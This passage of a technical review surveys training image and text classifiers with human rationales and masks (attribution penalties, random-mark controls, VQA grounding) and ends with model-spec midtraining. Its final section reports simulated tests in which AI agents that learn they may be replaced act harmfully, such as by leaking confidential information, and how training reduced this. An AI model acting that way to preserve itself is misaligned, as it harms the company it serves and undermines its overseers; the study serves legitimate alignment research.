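where n counts examples, d features and k classes. The outer terms are the ordinary classification loss and weight decay. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to gradients on irrelevant features.

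Penalising the gradient of the log probabilities worked better than penalising the gradient of the probabilities. The two-class case suggests why. If a model gives one class the probability p, calculated from a score z, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)·∂z/∂x. This approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so a confident model could rely on an irrelevant feature with almost no penalty. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)·∂z/∂x, which does not vanish as the model becomes confident.

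Ross and colleagues considered editing the inputs instead. They preferred a penalty because human marks can be imprecise, which makes deleting the marked features risky, and because editing inputs requires separate rules for each kind of data.

On the digits with a grey square in one corner, penalising gradients on the square raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same accuracy that the network reached on ordinary digits. On the combined flower and cancer data, the penalised network did almost exactly as well without the flower measurements as with them.

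In another experiment, two rules fitted a set of small coloured images equally well, and the network always learned the one about the corner pixels. Penalising gradients on the corners made it switch to the other rule. This required marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or on only 50 if every training batch included marked images. The evidence for the switch came from the gradients, which the penalty acts on, whereas the digit and flower experiments tested the network's answers.

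Setting λ₁ is difficult. Developers usually choose such weights by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favors models that rely on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. When λ₁ was far above that level, their network did no better than guessing.

Heo and colleagues later tried the penalty on harder images, in which one half showed a digit and the other half showed a colour that indicated the label. On a test set with misleading colours, a network trained without masks scored 15.1%. The penalty raised the score to 72.5%, and adding training on altered versions of the coloured half raised it to 96.9%.

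The penalty alone made the gradient on the coloured half very small, but it also shrank the gradient on the digit. The typical ratio of the first to the second was still 0.26, compared with 0.05 for a network trained to withstand changes to the coloured half.

Heo and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch. The penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the network classifying images as non-cancerous more often.

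### Four objectives based on one mask

Dembinsky and colleagues compared attribution penalties with edited training images, using the same masks for both. They pasted each item of clothing, resized and rotated, at a random position on a photograph, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to it. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of scene in the background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer that was already pretrained on images.

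They tested four objectives, adding each to the ordinary full-image loss with weight λ. In the table, m is the mask, 1 on the clothing and 0 elsewhere. The attribution map, a, is the size of the gradient at each pixel, scaled so that the map sums to 1.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A copy showing only the clothing, with the same label | cross-entropy(f(x_clothing), y) |
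| Uncertainty | A copy with the clothing covered, for which all classes should be equally probable | KL(f(x_covered), uniform) |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the mask | Σ a·(1 − m) |
| Alignment | A penalty on the mismatch between attribution and mask | 1 − cos(a, m) |

The four objectives follow *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which combined them to train models that answer questions about images. Each uses the human explanation as a prior. Invariance and Alignment constrain the attribution, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty constrain the answers to edited images.

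In the two-feature classifier, blanking out the shortcut means setting x₂ to 0, so Sufficiency adds the term (w₁ − 1)². Covering the causal feature means setting x₁ to 0, so Uncertainty adds w₂². Added to the ordinary loss, either term leads to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, as the attribution penalty does without weight decay. Sufficiency also penalizes the function with flat gradients that the attribution penalty missed, because that function outputs 0 at (1, 0), where the label is 1.

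But a nonlinear model can satisfy both Sufficiency and Uncertainty and still follow the shortcut. Consider

f(x) = x₁²x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂²).

This function is correct on the training data, correct when x₂ = 0, and undecided when x₁ = 0. But at (1, −1) it outputs −1, the value of the shortcut. The edited copies don't rule this out because none of them has the two features in conflict. An attribution penalty would discourage this particular function because its gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 at (1, 1), so there is some reason to combine the two approaches.

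### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on one set of images where the shortcut was as strong as in training and on another where it was random. For networks trained without masks, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on the first set and lowered it on the second, so these networks had learned to use the shortcut.

Sufficiency improved accuracy on the shifted test the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two attribution penalties improved it by at most 1.6 points on average, and Uncertainty rarely helped. The gains were clearest for strong shortcuts. On images without a shortcut, none of the objectives made a noteworthy difference.

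Accuracy on the matching test often fell as accuracy on the shifted test rose. This is expected, because the shortcut helps on the matching test and the network was using it less. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, though it started from higher accuracy and had less to gain.

The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when combined. Combining them helped with some patches but often reduced accuracy more on the matching test. However, Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, so tuning the weights jointly might work better.

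Sufficiency worked well for patches and strong background shortcuts but much less reliably for colour. Blanking out everything except the clothing removes a patch in the corner or a scene in the background. A tint also colours the clothing, so it survives in the edited copy and predicts the label as well as before. The attribution penalties have a similar problem, because a network that relies on the colour of the clothing can have all its attribution inside the mask. A mask can only mark where the relevant evidence is, and here the clothing and the shortcut occupy the same pixels.

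### Tests with only the clothing or only the shortcut

A network might become more accurate under shift without using the clothing more, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut. The clothing-only images had a uniform background in the dataset's average colour. The shortcut-only images showed either the patch or the tint on that same background, or the photograph with the clothing blanked out. The shortcut always matched the class in these images, so a network that relied on it completely could score 100%. Their measure, Φ, is accuracy on the clothing-only images minus accuracy on the shortcut-only images.

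Networks trained without masks relied mostly on the patch however strong a predictor it was, but relied mostly on the background or tint only when it was a strong predictor. Sufficiency most reliably made the networks rely more on the clothing, mainly when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly predictive background. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut-only images, but often lowered it on the clothing-only images as well. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

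Φ favours the objectives that train on similar edited images, and it can't show what a network does when the clothing and the shortcut conflict. The function f(x) above would get the best possible Φ because it is always right on the causal feature alone and always undecided on the shortcut alone. The shifted test includes conflicts, so the case for Sufficiency is strongest for patches and strong background shortcuts, where results improved on both tests.

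### Attribution inside the object

The attribution penalties did best on plausibility, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured mainly as the share of total attribution that falls on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it only modestly.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The attribution map sums to 1, so the Invariance loss equals 1 minus the share of attribution inside the mask. An evaluation that uses the same plain gradients as training therefore measures almost exactly what the penalty optimised, but on new images and for the predicted class instead of the correct one.

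Other attribution methods provide a more independent check. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are also based on gradients, showed similar improvements. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes, showed weaker and less consistent improvements. These three methods come closer to testing what the model relies on, so their weaker results are consistent with the small gains in accuracy.

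Scaling the map to sum to 1 also stops a network from reducing the Invariance loss by shrinking all its gradients equally. So the general shrinkage that Heo and colleagues observed can't explain why the penalties changed behaviour so little here.

### Why faithfulness scores can fall as behaviour improves

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, usually 5% at a time. They did this once starting with the pixels that the explanation ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps from the top of the ranking, and 0 otherwise, and let Lᵢ be the same for steps from the bottom. Over n steps, the score is

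Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

A high score means the answer changes quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed and stays the same when the lowest-ranked ones are. The cubic factor gives most of the weight to the early steps, so a step halfway through counts for about an eighth as much as the first.

Invariance and Alignment improved this score in some settings, mainly for gradient-based explanations. Sufficiency often lowered it for ResNet18. When the background shortcut was strongest, Sufficiency improved accuracy under shift and Φ but lowered the score for all six attribution methods.

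When a network relies on a coloured patch, an explanation that points to the patch scores well for faithfulness, because removing the patch changes the answer. If training then teaches the network to use the clothing as well, the score can fall even though the network relies on the patch less than before. Dembinsky and colleagues calculated the scores on images where the shortcut was as strong as in training, so the patch and the clothing usually supported the same answer. Replacing the highest-ranked clothing pixels leaves the patch in place, which can keep the answer unchanged.

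Dembinsky and colleagues give a different account of one such case, in which they combined all four objectives on images with the strongest patch. Accuracy under shift, Φ and attribution on the clothing all improved, but the faithfulness scores fell. They think training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the explanations no longer showed how much the network still relied on the patch. Both accounts could be true, and the scores alone do not distinguish them.

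### Masks on chest X-rays

An earlier comparison used medical images, where a shortcut can be harder to separate from the evidence. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia. Most of the training images of sick patients came from one of two collections in the heart data, and from one of two camera angles in the pneumonia data. The test sets reversed these patterns.

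For masked training, Viviano and colleagues shuffled the pixels outside the marked region and trained only on the edited images. They also tried Ross and colleagues' penalty and two others. GradMask, a variant of Ross and colleagues' penalty, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations on the full and masked images. The table shows the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.50 is chance. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the marked region matches the areas whose removal changes the output most.

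| Training | Heart, shifted AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, shifted AUC | Pneumonia, overlap | Pneumonia without shortcut, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

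Training on masked images improved results under shift on both tasks, while Ross and colleagues' penalty did not help on either. But GradMask, another penalty, did nearly as well as masked images on the heart data, so the form of the penalty matters. When the pneumonia data had no shortcut, the network trained on masked images performed no better than chance, possibly because it never saw a complete X-ray during training. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the full images and adding the edited ones.

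With masked training images, overlap with the marked region fell slightly on both tasks as the AUC rose, so the networks' outputs still depended on areas outside that region. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere. A higher AUC under shift therefore does not show that a network relies only on what people marked.

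### How far the comparison carries

For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test. Picking the best of five results on the same test tends to overstate the gains. The bias is probably small, since the same procedure found no noteworthy gain on images without a shortcut. But a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a test, and might choose a worse weight. Choosing weights for accuracy also understates how much the penalties can change attribution. When Dembinsky and colleagues chose them for attribution instead, the gains became more consistent, with Invariance and Alignment still ahead.

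Their shortcuts are synthetic, and two of the three are easy to separate from the object. Natural shortcuts may be more like the tint or the differences between X-ray collections. They also penalised only plain gradients during training. Ying and colleagues had found that plain gradients worked best among the methods they tried, but penalising another kind of attribution might change behaviour more.

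Dembinsky and colleagues argue that attribution penalties can still work when the rationale is causally grounded and matches the process that generated the data. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) also stresses mask quality and warns that general-purpose segmentation models can highlight regions irrelevant to the task.

Their example of a causally grounded rationale comes from *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025). The task is to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves. An ordinary network attended to the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. Talies and colleagues instead rewarded attribution that matched the stress field around the tip, calculated from an established fracture mechanics formula.

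Talies and colleagues trained ten networks with each target and measured how often a network marked exactly one connected region as the tip. On the data least like the training set, networks without guidance did so in 86% of images, and networks guided towards all areas above a stress threshold did so in 94%. But a target based on the same physics that faded gradually with the stress gave only 67%, less than either of two deliberately misleading targets (78% and 85%). So a physically correct rationale was not enough, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers turned it into a target. The measure doesn't check whether the marked region is in the right place, because these images had no labels.

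It is also unclear whether causal grounding explains the difference between the two studies. In the clothing images, the mask covers exactly the object that determines the label, so it is about as well grounded as a mask can be. The studies also differ in task and attribution method. Talies and colleagues penalised maps computed from the network's internal layers, and such maps may be harder to change without changing how the network works.

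### Supervising attention on text

Attribution penalties have also improved results under shift on text. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the e-SNLI explanations to guide the attention of BERT. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. They took "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" from this sentence as the important words and spread the target attention dᵢ evenly over them. They then added the penalty

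(λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²,

where aₕᵢ is the attention that head h, one of H supervised attention units in the last layer, pays to word i. Supervising three of the twelve heads worked best.

Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on the SNLI test set and from 79.36% to 80.15% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It rose by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two sets of sentence pairs from other sources and by 1.59 points on HANS. All these gains were statistically significant. Shuffled targets lowered accuracy on the sets for which Stacey and colleagues report shuffled results. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a set designed to be especially difficult for models.

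These gains are small, but they came with the full training set of about 550,000 pairs. When Ross, Peters and Marasović trained models to write the e-SNLI explanations, the training tended to go from helping to hurting as the amount of data grew. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the contrast agrees with Pruthi and colleagues' finding that marks helped more as a prior than as a target.

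A model can do better under distribution shift without relying more on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier with a similar attention penalty. Its average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews unlike the training data, largely because fewer training runs turned out badly. Agreement between its last-layer attention and human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. But agreement barely changed (from 58.5 to 58.4) when measured with DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers. The penalty had apparently changed the last layer's attention while the classifier continued to use other words in the layers below.

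Ferreira and colleagues then applied a strict limit to a measure of attention that combines all the layers. This raised agreement under DecompX to 76.9, but F1 fell on every test set, including all four that differed from the training data. By contrast, the penalty that improved results under shift barely changed which words the classifier seemed to use. They studied one task and one pretrained model, and they inferred reliance from attributions rather than by changing individual words and rerunning the classifier.

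## Whether the marked features matter: random and irrelevant rationales

An attribution penalty can raise accuracy under distribution shift while barely changing which words a classifier uses. As with written explanations, the gain may come from regularisation, regardless of which words the person marked. Researchers can test this by training on random or irrelevant rationales. If these help as much as correct ones, the gain does not depend on which words the person marked.

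The two-feature classifier shows what to expect if the marks do matter. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, marking the causal feature left a weight of about 0.01 on the shortcut, and marking the shortcut by mistake left 0.98. Now suppose the annotator marks one of the two features at random in each example. The penalty then falls on each feature half the time, so on average it is

(λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²),

which is ordinary weight decay. Both weights shrink to about 0.40 and the split stays equal. Right, random and wrong marks should therefore produce three clearly different models.

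Random marks can do harm, as the shuffled e-SNLI explanations may have done, so the comparison needs a third model trained without any marks. The random marks should also resemble the real ones in everything but position. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* describes a 2026 control of this kind, which picks random patches with the same total area as the true foreground and keeps the same patches each time the model sees that image.

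### Two methods that worked equally well with wrong marks

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. It can often guess the answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The dataset VQA-CP v2 exposes such guessing by using different answer frequencies in training and test. For yes-or-no questions, the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

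*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both fine-tune the UpDn model, which represents an image as a set of detected regions. They measure how sensitive an answer is to a region by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the region's features. HINT penalises the model if its ranking of the regions by sensitivity differs from the ranking in human attention maps. SCR penalises it if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. SCR took its important regions from people's written explanations.

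Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant marks, made by inverting the human importance scores, and with random scores, which they either fixed once or redrew on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. The ordinary test comes from VQA v2, where the common answers are the same in training and test.

| Marks | HINT, shifted test | SCR, shifted test | HINT, ordinary test | SCR, ordinary test |
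|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On the shifted test, models trained on wrong marks scored within 0.2 points of models trained on human marks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The two kinds of model were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

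All the versions lost accuracy on the ordinary test, and their accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by reducing the model's reliance on how common each answer is. To check, they replaced the marks with a loss term that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This term raised accuracy on the shifted test to 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the training data.

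The choice of marks had some effect, but it differed by question type and roughly cancels in the overall score. Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where UpDn scored 41.1%, SCR with human marks 70.3% and SCR with random marks 74.7%. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, UpDn scored 47.2%, SCR with human marks 48.0% and SCR with random marks 45.1%. Human marks did better than random ones on these questions mainly because the random marks lowered the score.

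The human marks also had little influence on the models' attributions. With HINT, the rank correlation between sensitivity and human importance rose only from 0.01 to 0.10. The most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones for just 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These results are strong evidence that the two methods did not succeed by teaching models to rely on the marked regions. A method that conveyed the marks better might still benefit from them.

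### A method that needs the right marks

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS, which combines the Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment objectives, partly in response to this result. They tested it with UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which use photographs. Only VQA-HAT has marks made by people, who sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question. The marks for the other two come from the programs that generated the questions.

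To create a shift, they grouped questions by their first few words and split each group unevenly between the training side and the shifted test. On VQA-HAT they left out yes-or-no and number questions, where a model could most easily gain accuracy by forgetting common answers. To measure the benefit of regularisation, they also trained a model without marks, hiding a new random set of regions each time it saw an input. The table shows accuracy on the shifted tests.

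| Dataset | Labels only | Random hiding | VisFIS, right marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved results when the marks were correct but worsened them when the marks were random. It also raised accuracy on the unshifted tests by 1.2 to 3.0 points, as Shrestha and colleagues had said a properly grounded model should. HINT and SCR gave no significant gain on any of these tests over the better of the two models without marks.

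The fairest way to measure what the marks add is to compare them with random hiding. On CLEVR-XAI, random hiding accounts for about a third of the 7.0-point gain, leaving 4.7 points for the marks. That dataset's split may also have been favourable. When Ying and colleagues split the same questions in three other ways, VisFIS gained 2.4 to 3.4 points over labels alone.

They then used random marks for one objective at a time and kept the correct marks for the other three. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random marks for Sufficiency, 39.6% for Alignment and 41.9% for Uncertainty. With random marks for Invariance it was 44.2%, so that objective worked just as well without correct information about which regions were irrelevant.

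The result for Invariance matches the two-feature calculation, in which a penalty on randomly chosen features amounts to weight decay. But the other objectives still had the correct marks, so the marks for Invariance may have been redundant. Random marks harm Sufficiency most because this objective hides the same regions of an image throughout training. If those regions include the evidence, the model has to learn the answer from something else, such as the wording of the question.

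Alignment alone raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points and Sufficiency alone raised it by 4.1, but Sufficiency with the right marks was only 1.8 points better than hiding features at random. Alignment helped much less on Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing images. Ying and colleagues' models receive a small set of detected objects instead of pixels, which may make it easier for an attribution penalty to change what the models use.

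### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

HINT and similar methods are based on the assumption that a model will answer better if its explanations agree more with human ones. But across Ying and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility (agreement with human explanations) and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. VisFIS lowered the average rank correlation between model and human importance from 0.29 to 0.23 while raising accuracy.

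The result changed when Ying and colleagues grouped about 4 million individual predictions by the faithfulness of the explanation. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. This makes sense because a plausible explanation is evidence of good reasoning only if it describes how the model reasoned. They suggest that marks help by making faithful explanations more plausible, but acknowledge that these correlations need not be causal.

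They also tested whether measures of good reasoning predict accuracy under shift. Across models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift, while accuracy on inputs containing only the marked regions had a correlation of 0.33. Adding the marked-region measure and two similar ones to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction.

### Marks that point to missing or wrong evidence

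Even a careful annotator's marks can be wrong by the time they reach the model. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the detected objects contained all the relevant information for only 30% of their GQA training questions. Researchers usually match marks to detected objects by location, and more than half of the objects selected this way were irrelevant to the question.

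Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training inputs and matched marks by content as well as location. They then tested UpDn on shifted questions whose inputs contained the relevant objects. HINT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points under the usual training but raised it by 1.6 with these corrections, and VisFIS's gain rose from 1.7 points to 6.3. VisFIS gained only 3.9 points when the missing objects were added but marks were still matched by location alone, so more accurate marks helped. The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the image annotations are sparser and the questions refer less directly to objects.

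The choice of marks also matters for more recent models. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B with the same attention penalty and four sets of automatically generated marks. The paper's own method alters regions of an image and marks those that change the answers of two other models. On new images from the training dataset, these marks raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while two of the other sets lowered it by more than a point, so the penalty alone was evidently not enough to help.

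Ranking the four sets by accuracy also gave the same order as ranking them by overlap with human marks, although Jojic and colleagues measured overlap on only 50 image-question pairs. On three other datasets, their marks produced gains of between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Where the marks are placed also matters when they are used as inputs. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), boxes around the relevant region helped a vision-language model, while random boxes hurt it.

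### Better-placed attribution without better performance

Viviano and colleagues asked whether networks that attend more to the marked region also do better under distribution shift. Besides the chest X-rays, they made synthetic images for the task of telling one cross from two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test images reversed this rule. A network trained only on labels learned to use the box's position and ranked the test images almost perfectly backwards, with an AUC near 0.

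Masks around the crosses largely solved the problem. Across training runs, networks with more attribution on the crosses also had a higher AUC. Training on masked images was an exception. Those networks counted the crosses correctly, but their attribution still included the box.

On the X-rays, attribution was no longer related to performance. For pneumonia, GradMask gave the best overlap between the gradients and the marked region (0.17, compared with 0.10 without masks), but its AUC was no better than guessing. Another method trained the network to produce features that a second network could not use to distinguish full images from masked ones. It raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.62, while overlap, measured by removing parts of the image, stayed about the same (0.08 and 0.07).

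The type of shortcut probably explains the difference. The box is in one place outside the mask, whereas a change of camera angle or hospital, like the tint on the clothing images, also affects the area inside it. The mask for the heart data was also crude, a circle that excluded only the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location, and caution that they used small datasets and large shifts. Their main experiments did not include random masks, so some of the improvement under shift could come from regularisation.

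### Testing a learned reason on new shapes

If attribution maps are unreliable, researchers can instead test whether a model applies the intended rule to new kinds of images. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) did this with networks trained on very few examples. It also did not use attribution in training, partly because an attribution penalty and the label loss can push the same weights in opposite directions.

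Their network has convolutional layers f, which extract features from the image x, followed by a linear mapping layer m and a classifier. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The network predicts the label from the full image, and the label loss updates all the weights.
2. The network extracts features from a copy of the image, x′, that shows only the marked region. Training then updates m alone to reduce KL(softmax(f(x′)) ‖ softmax(m(f(x)))).

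The mapping layer learns to turn the features of the full image into those of the marked part. The classifier receives only this layer's output, and the network needs no mask at test time.

In one task, the network decides whether a triangle points up or down, and the mask shows the tip and part of the base. For the new test, Tao and Shokri keep only the middle vertical slice of each test triangle. This leaves a pentagon that points the same way but lacks the triangle's two outer corners. The table shows average accuracy over 30 networks trained on equal numbers of upward and downward triangles.

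| Training images | Triangles, labels only | Triangles, two-stage | Pentagons, labels only | Pentagons, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.5 | 73.2 | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| 50 | 72.6 | 83.9 | 71.3 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 87.4 | 67.3 | 85.5 |

Networks trained with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty scored between 56% and 61% on the pentagons. A second test gave similar results. Networks learned to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads, and then classified the heads without the bodies. With 100 training images, they scored 81.3% after two-stage training and 62.3% after training on labels alone.

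Tao and Shokri take these results as evidence that their networks learned the suggested reasons. But the networks trained only on labels did almost as well on pentagons as on triangles. With 100 training images, the advantage of two-stage training was 18.7 points on triangles and 18.2 on pentagons. If the label-only networks had relied on the outer corners, the gap should have widened. The pentagon test therefore shows that what the two-stage networks learned carries over to a new shape, but not that they used a different reason from the label-only networks.

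Much of the advantage may come from more reliable training. With 100 triangles, the standard deviation of accuracy was 17.5 points across label-only networks and 1.8 across two-stage networks, which suggests that many label-only runs barely learned the task. Tao and Shokri also chose the best of three learning rates for each stage of their method but used a single, higher rate for the label-only networks.

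In a more direct test of shortcuts, each training image had a small square added, on the left for upward triangles and on the right for downward ones. After training on 100 such images, two-stage networks scored 78.4% on triangles without squares, and label-only networks scored 60.6%. These scores were 9.0 and 8.1 points lower, respectively, than after training on clean images, though the label-only networks were closer to chance and so had less room to fall. With 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, a similar shortcut lowered accuracy by 17.5 points for the two-stage networks and 23.6 for the label-only networks.

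The two-stage networks therefore still learned to use the square, and Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot restrict a model to the right reasons. They report no results with random masks, which would show how much of the benefit depends on marking the tip and the base.

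## Documents that give reasons for a model's intended behaviour

A rationale or free-text explanation gives the reason for one example's label. Developers of language models also write down reasons for how a model should behave in general. For example, the AI company Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should behave and why. If a model learns to imitate text about such a document, the reasons are a training target. If that text then changes what the model learns from later examples, the reasons also act as a prior.

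Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, sets out the behaviour a developer wants. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. These conversations often fit more than one principle, so Li and colleagues added a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In midtraining, the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss the behaviour in the spec and the reasons for it.

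### One set of cheese preferences, two reasons

The simplest experiment used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American ones. The preferences could also be only about cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each of the two values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. After fine-tuning, the copy midtrained on affordability preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy midtrained on American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

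Models trained on the documents and given general instruction training, but not trained on the cheese chats, showed the intended value less than models also trained on the chats. Fine-tuning on the chats therefore strengthened a value that the documents had supplied. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and including both without that link was not enough.

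These results are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on. A model that picks the cheaper of two coats may be responding to the price or to something that tends to go with a low price, such as a plain style. A direct test would change only the price.

### How imitated text can act as a prior

Let D be the documents and Y the demonstrations that follow. If the two are independent once the parameters θ are fixed, then

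p(θ|D,Y) ∝ p(Y|θ) p(θ|D).

Fitting the documents gives p(θ|D), which replaces the prior when the model learns from the demonstrations. With an attribution penalty, someone must decide in advance what a reason implies for the weights. Here, training on the text determines how the reasons change the weights, based on what the model has already learned about language.

The two-feature classifier shows how this can work. Gradient descent updates both weights equally until they sum to 1, so any initial difference between them remains at the end. If earlier training on text has left the weights at (0.8, 0), fine-tuning on the labels moves them to (0.9, 0.1), whereas weights that start at (0, 0.8) end at (0.1, 0.9). After identical fine-tuning, both models fit the labels perfectly but rely on different features.

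A starting point constrains the model less than a penalty does, because it adds nothing to the loss during fine-tuning. Suppose the features differ in 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and the label in those examples follows x₂. The other 98% determine only the sum of the weights, so they do not conflict with the 2%, and enough training leads to (0, 1) from any starting point. If the loss included an attribution penalty on w₂ with λ = 1, the weights would instead settle at about (0.89, 0.07).

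The algebra cannot show whether text about a value moves a real network's weights in the intended direction. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gave early evidence that statements in training text affect how language models generalise, even when the statements conflict with patterns in the training examples. The effect appeared in models with only 330 million parameters, and word overlap between the prompt and the statements did not explain it.

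### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a safety problem. In simulated scenarios, a model handles a company's email, finds out that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential information. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations, very different from the test scenarios.

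Training on both documents and demonstrations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but without the documents reduced it only to 48% and 14%. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the Qwen models, unlike the Llama models, had been instruction-trained before they were trained on the documents.

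Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar rate, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. With the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, but both rates were too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues tested whether the reasons themselves mattered by comparing three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the spec with reasons. They generated the same amount of training data from each. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, so some of the benefit of a fuller spec does not depend on reasons.

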